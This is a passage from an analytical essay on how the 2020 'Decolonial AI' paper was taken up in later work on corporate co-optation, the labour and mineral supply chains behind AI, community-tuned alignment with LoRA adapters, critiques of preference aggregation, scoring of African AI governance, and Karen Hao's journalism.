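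Web searches turn up no named critic who accuses the 2020 paper of co-optation. Adams, Çetin and Mollema all direct the warning at decolonial AI in general. The paper still looks like an obvious target, because two of its authors were from Google's AI laboratory. Png was a former intern in the laboratory's ethics team, according to VentureBeat's *DeepMind researchers propose rebuilding the AI industry on a base of anticolonialism*.

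The paper's text gives the suspicion some support. Mohamed, Png and Isaac write that today's technology corporations "could be described as metropoles of technological power", which by implication includes Google. They name Cambridge Analytica and Palantir in specific cases of misconduct, and say what each company did and to whom, but they examine no such case at Google or DeepMind. The body of the paper never mentions Google, and DeepMind appears only as an affiliation. The toxicity scorer in their best example of reverse tutelage was Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, so the paper presents a Google product as a success without naming it. Mollema, who did not work for Google or DeepMind, criticised DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis by name for presenting AI as a solution to climate change.

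There are innocent explanations for the omission. Journalists and scholars had already documented the two named cases, and employees often cannot discuss their own company's work openly. The authors' disclaimer that their views were personal may have let them speak more freely, but it also meant that DeepMind had not committed to any of their proposals. Even so, the omission weakens the paper, which recommends critical technical practice but never shows its two DeepMind authors applying it to a DeepMind system.

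The authors' later work is their best defence. Png had already called for ceding power in her interview with Engadget, and her 2022 paper on governance criticised participation without control. That year Isaac and Mohamed published *Power to the People?*, on participatory AI, with Birhane and four others. In Mollema's summary, they warned that industry can co-opt participation, and that participation cannot replace democratic decisions and does not amount to inclusion. They also held that no single form of it suits every setting.

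Two of them had recommended this method in 2020, so the warning about it makes a cynical reading of their motives less plausible. The danger remains, because a company can publish such a warning and still decide for itself which of the participants' requests to grant.

Companies can also influence policy without borrowing anyone's vocabulary. Chinasa Okolo, a policy specialist at the United Nations' office for digital technologies according to the AI Now Institute, calls this corporate capture in *Corporate Interests Must Not Co-Opt Africa's AI Moment* (2026). She reports that at least 20 African countries have published AI strategies or policy frameworks, and that Google, Meta and Microsoft supported the drafting of Nigeria's strategy. In Brazil, lobbying by OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google led the government in 2025 to remove content recommendation algorithms from the high-risk category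 in its AI Act. Okolo thinks the risk is higher in Africa, where governments have less capacity to regulate. When she raised this on a conference panel in Morocco, an employee of an American semiconductor company responded by listing its initiatives across the continent.

Okolo does not mention the 2020 paper, but her examples expose a weakness in its discussion of governance, which is mostly about rich countries and international bodies and only briefly about industry as a force that imposes its own standards. Okolo wants dedicated public funding for regulators, disclosure of lobbying and the full terms of partnerships, and joint negotiation by African governments. These measures would constrain companies even if their engineers had not read decolonial theory.

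They would also cost money that many governments lack. In *A Lesson for the Global Majority on External AI Influence*, published in her newsletter Digital Cognoscente, Okolo writes that she is not completely opposed to corporate partnerships, because outside funding is the main reliable way to pay for AI research in many countries, especially in Africa. Those governments may have to negotiate for research money with the same companies they are trying to regulate.

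## Later use in alignment research, governance and journalism, 2023 to 2026

### Labour, minerals and Western companies

Much of "Decolonial AI" concerns what AI systems do to people. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*, published in the same journal, Muldoon and Wu (2023) examined how companies produce those systems. Both papers draw on Quijano and consider the four areas of control he called the colonial matrix of power, but Muldoon and Wu concentrated on two of them, the economy and knowledge.

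They argued first that AI depends on a supply chain that follows colonial patterns of trade. Africa supplies about 60 per cent of the world's tantalum, a metal used in electronics, and rising demand has polluted water in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They also claimed that the AI industry divides labour internationally, with the good jobs in Western technology hubs and the worst ones in poorer countries. Finally, they argued that AI companies treat Western knowledge as universal. ImageNet, a collection of pictures that researchers everywhere have used to train and test models, took 45 per cent of its images from the United States and only about 1 per cent each from China and India.

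Their main example on labour is Sama, a San Francisco firm whose Kenyan employees labelled violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could keep it out of ChatGPT. The employees worked nine-hour shifts for $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Sama described itself as an "ethical AI" company that had lifted 50,000 people out of poverty.

Of the 2020 paper's three forms of harm, Muldoon and Wu broaden exploitation the most. In 2020, it mainly covered data labellers and people on whom companies test their products, and Muldoon and Wu add miners. They treat oppression by automated decisions as one result of biased data and Western assumptions, and give much less space to dispossession through policy, which took up two of the 2020 paper's five sites. They cite the paper for the term "algorithmic coloniality" and for its warning against sorting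 everyone into oppressors and oppressed, but they organise their argument differently.

The new emphasis makes it clearer who profits. It also focuses on Western companies, whereas Mohamed, Png and Isaac included the New Delhi police and the Kenyan government among their cases. Muldoon and Wu acknowledge in their conclusion that China has both suffered under European powers and pursued its own expansion, and they leave the subject to later research.

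Muldoon and Wu do less to show that colonial history caused the division of labour. Outside the United States, the largest groups of online pieceworkers live in India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Indonesia and the Philippines, all former colonies, but they do not compare these countries with a poor country that escaped colonial rule, such as Nepal. The middle of the supply chain they describe also fits the colonial pattern badly, since much of the refining and assembly happens in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and Japan was itself a colonial power.

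### Whose values a model follows

In its paragraph on safety, "Decolonial AI" asked whose values engineers put into a system. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) soon made that question more concrete. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers from a language model. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Many of these people are low-paid contractors, so alignment now relies on ghost work, which the paper had treated as a separate subject.

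Varshney, a researcher at IBM, calls the 2020 paper "seminal" in *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023) and quotes its remark that metropoles have the power to impose values and standards. He thinks the literature that followed neglected one colonial mechanism, moral absolutism, in which a powerful party treats its own ethics as correct for everyone.

He finds it in three places. First, companies that offer a model only through their own servers prevent users from retraining it. Second, companies begin from Western moral philosophy and apply the result everywhere. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, for example, was a list of principles that drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. (In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a document that explains the reasons behind its principles. The change addresses part of the complaint about context, though the company still writes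 the document.) Third, companies express values as explicit instructions, which leaves out traditions that teach morality through stories, dance or ritual.

Varshney's alternative comes from Hindu thought, which distinguishes duties common to everyone from *viśeṣa-dharma*, what is right for a particular person in a particular situation. A doctor may believe in telling the truth and still lie to a patient to spare them a shock. He sets four requirements: developers must be able to retune the model, values must come from the communities that will use it, those values need not take the form of commands, and the method must be cheap. His system would work as follows:

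1. A provider releases a language model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download.
2. A community sets out its values in whatever form it normally uses, and engineers turn them into training data.
3. Developers use the data to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, by a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).
4. They put the adapter in an open library, where others can use, revise or contradict it.
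5. When a user writes to the model, a selector looks at the request and the social context and applies one or more adapters. It learns from feedback which choices suit which contexts.

LoRA makes this affordable. Suppose one layer of a model has a square grid of weights, *W*, with *d* rows and *d* columns. Ordinary retraining can change all *d*² weights. LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin grids, *B* with *d* rows and *r* columns and *A* with *r* rows and *d* columns, so developers train only 2*dr* numbers. If *d* is 4,096 and *r* is 8, they train 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

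Part of the scheme already exists. Jacaranda Health, which runs a maternal health service in East Africa, made a Swahili model called UlizaLlama by training Meta's Llama 2 on a further 322 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and then on questions about health and farming. Steps two and five are the hard parts. Varshney admits that nobody yet knows how to extract values reliably from metaphor, and that context-specific harms have no standard tests. Earlier alignment researchers had tried the kind of selector he wants, but not with language models.

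The selector also brings back the question of whose values apply, because its designer decides what counts as context. That person therefore has much of the power Varshney wanted to take from the model's provider. A community's values can be oppressive too. *Viśeṣa-dharma* depends partly on a person's station, and an adapter trained on the views of a dominant caste could produce advice telling Dalits to accept their station. Varshney replies to this objection, quoting another writer, that caste can be separated from Hinduism. That may be true of the philosophy, but none of his four requirements would rule out such an adapter.

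He dismisses the objection that open models are dangerous too quickly. He cites an argument that they add negligible risk, and calls it decolonial to dismantle "paternalistic arguments" for control. That argument was about the models of 2023, and today's are far more capable. His position also suits his employer, which, as he discloses, belongs to the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open models. Still, he gives engineers more to build than the 2020 paper did. He calls himself a technological solutionist and regards "reductionist" as a badge of honour, in sharp contrast to Birhane and Talat, who worry about abstraction.

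In *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, Zhang and Lu objected in 2026 to treating people's preferences as neutral data. Combining preferences into one target assumes that different values fit on a single scale and that the people who hold them stand in equal positions. Varshney gives an example of why the second assumption fails. Firms that supply human feedback may withhold pay from workers who do not give the judgements the developer wants. The feedback then partly reflects the developer's own preferences, because the workers need the money.

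Zhang and Lu use the 2020 paper's three forms of harm but draw mostly on other authors to define them. They cite the paper for the general point that computing reproduces old inequalities. Dispossession, one of the three, changes the most in meaning, since it concerned policy in the 2020 paper but Zhang and Lu use it to mean that AI systems favour knowledge a computer can process and push other knowledge aside.

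Zhang and Lu also criticise attempts to fix alignment by adding "Global South users" or "Indigenous communities" as further groups with fixed preferences. A well-paid programmer and a content moderator may live in the same city and have opposite interests in an AI system. The criticism also applies to Varshney's community adapters. Zhang and Lu would give more authority to people exposed to harm, and would define them by their position in the system instead of their culture. They would also replace the adding up of preferences with solidarity among people who share a risk.

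This would change who is heard, but a developer would still have to settle disputes among those people. Moderators might want a strict filter that spares them from reading abuse, while queer users might want a looser one that does not flag their slang. Both groups are exposed to harm. Giving their views extra weight would still mean aggregating preferences, and solidarity does not determine where the developer should set the filter. Zhang and Lu describe their proposal as more a critical lens than a design blueprint.

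AI researchers still read the 2020 paper itself. A reading group at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, discussed it on 2 May 2025. The group's slides, *Critical Science RG* (2025), cover the paper's three harms, five sites and three tactics, and pose its opening questions about values and power for discussion. They describe reverse tutelage as "reciprocal engagement", a milder phrase that loses the idea that the centre is the pupil.

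### Scoring African governments

Ayana, Dese and colleagues (2024), in *Decolonizing global AI governance*, tried to measure how far ten countries in sub-Saharan Africa had decolonised their AI governance. Five took part in the authors' own research network on AI and epidemics. The other five ranked highest among the region's remaining countries in a 2022 index of governments' readiness for AI. The researchers read government websites, strategies, reports and social media, scored each country from 0 to 1 on five indicators, and checked the results with independent consultants from each country.

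| Country | AI institution | AI strategy | Sovereignty a priority | Data protection | Use of local data | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rwanda | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| Mauritius | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Ghana | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Kenya | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Ethiopia | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
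| Nigeria | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| South Africa | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Senegal | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Seychelles | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Cameroon | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

They then rounded each average to the nearest quarter and labelled Rwanda "decolonization-responsive", Cameroon "decolonization-blind" and the other eight countries "decolonization-aware". These labels suggest larger differences than the scores support. Cameroon and Senegal differ by a single step on one indicator, whether the country has a body to guide AI governance, yet "blind" is supposed to mean that a government ignores the problem and does nothing. Ghana's entry is also inconsistent, because they call its strategy "non-existent" but still give it 0.75.

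A more basic problem is that the scores mostly reward states for having institutions. A government could get full marks for a data protection law copied from Europe. Kenya gets full marks for data protection, although Kenyans had to take their government to court over its biometric identity scheme. None of the indicators covers who wrote the rules or whether the people affected can challenge them, which was Png's main concern in 2022. *Decolonial critique in AI policy-making and policy analysis* (2024), a handbook chapter, recommends decolonial critique partly because it allows a more critical account of the state.

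Ayana and colleagues cite Png when they define the decolonisation of AI governance. They cite the 2020 paper once, to support their remark that several theories inform the decolonisation of science and technology. Their study began as a report they sent to the United Nations in response to its call for papers on global AI governance. The study criticises the UN's AI advisory body for taking most of its members from the Global North. The submission does not show that UN officials adopted these arguments.

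### Karen Hao and the language of empire

Karen Hao's article on the paper, *The problems AI has today go back centuries*, appeared in *MIT Technology Review* in July 2020 and improved on one of the paper's arguments. Hao noted that ghost work had grown in the Philippines, Kenya and India, former American and British colonies, because their workers were cheap and spoke English. Low wages alone would not favour these countries over equally poor ones, but English is a direct legacy of colonial rule. Isaac told her that the theory provided "a new grammar and vocabulary" for discussing problems that seemed unrelated.

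In April 2022, Hao (2022) wrote on Twitter that she had discovered scholarship on AI and colonialism two years earlier, and the idea had "haunted" her and pushed her to investigate. The timing fits the paper's publication, but she did not name it there. In the introduction to the resulting series, MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022), Hao gives most credit to *The Costs of Connection*, Couldry and Mejias's book on data colonialism. She also linked to her 2020 article and hoped the series would suggest what a "decolonial AI" might look like.

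The series reported on surveillance in South Africa, data labelling in Venezuela, ride-hailing drivers in Indonesia and a Māori language project in New Zealand. The Venezuelan case complicates her earlier explanation of ghost work. Labelling companies went there because an economic crisis had left people desperate, and English had little to do with it. Colonial history may help explain why such work goes to some countries, but a recent economic collapse better explains why it goes to others.

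Hao later wrote *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI and the AI industry. In an interview that the AI Now Institute published before India's AI summit in 2026, she argued against calling poorer countries "data rich" because it encourages them to trade their data, minerals and labour for a say in AI. She wanted them to build small, specialised systems instead. She did not mention the 2020 paper, though one of her examples was the Deep Learning Indaba, which Mohamed had helped to lead.

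Her main example was Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station with a large archive of recordings of older speakers. Too few people knew the language well enough to transcribe the recordings, so the station built a speech recognition tool, consulted its community throughout and refused to give the data to large technology companies. Te Hiku's approach comes closer to the community ownership Mohamed and colleagues wanted than Varshney's adapters do, because an adapter still needs somebody else's large model. But transcription is a narrow task, and a country that wants a general assistant for its schools or clinics could not get one this way. It would probably have to adapt a foreign model, as Jacaranda did.

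Other writers have passed on the paper's ideas without naming it. In *Why AI must be decolonized to fulfill its true potential*, an article for Chatham House's magazine, Zimeta (2023) mentions "researchers at DeepMind identifying tactics for de-centring western norms" and cites Hao's series. Her own main example is genomic research, about 86 per cent of which uses the genes of people of white European ancestry, who make up roughly 12 per cent of the world's population. AI trained on this research may work badly for everyone else and miss clues to new drugs. She also wants technology companies to report on their social and environmental effects, as firms in older industries do.

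In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV used the word "colonialism" in an encyclical to describe the AI industry's power. Paolo Benanti's column *Colonialismo digitale*, published in the Vatican's newspaper *L'Osservatore Romano* in 2021, drew on the 2020 paper to argue that technical thinking needs help from the humanities and from faith. The column does not show that the Pope or his advisers used the paper.

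Couldry and Mejias (2026), in *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, welcomed the encyclical and answered Slobodian's complaint that such language is at best a loose metaphor. They agreed with him that capitalism still organises the world, but argued that colonialism has two basic principles, a drive to seize vast assets globally for an elite and a way of thinking that justifies it. They saw both in companies that train language models on almost everything that writers, artists and musicians have made, and that take land and natural resources for their data centres. This definition is broad enough to include many ordinary multinational mining companies, and race, which Quijano put at the foundation of colonial power, is not one of the two principles.
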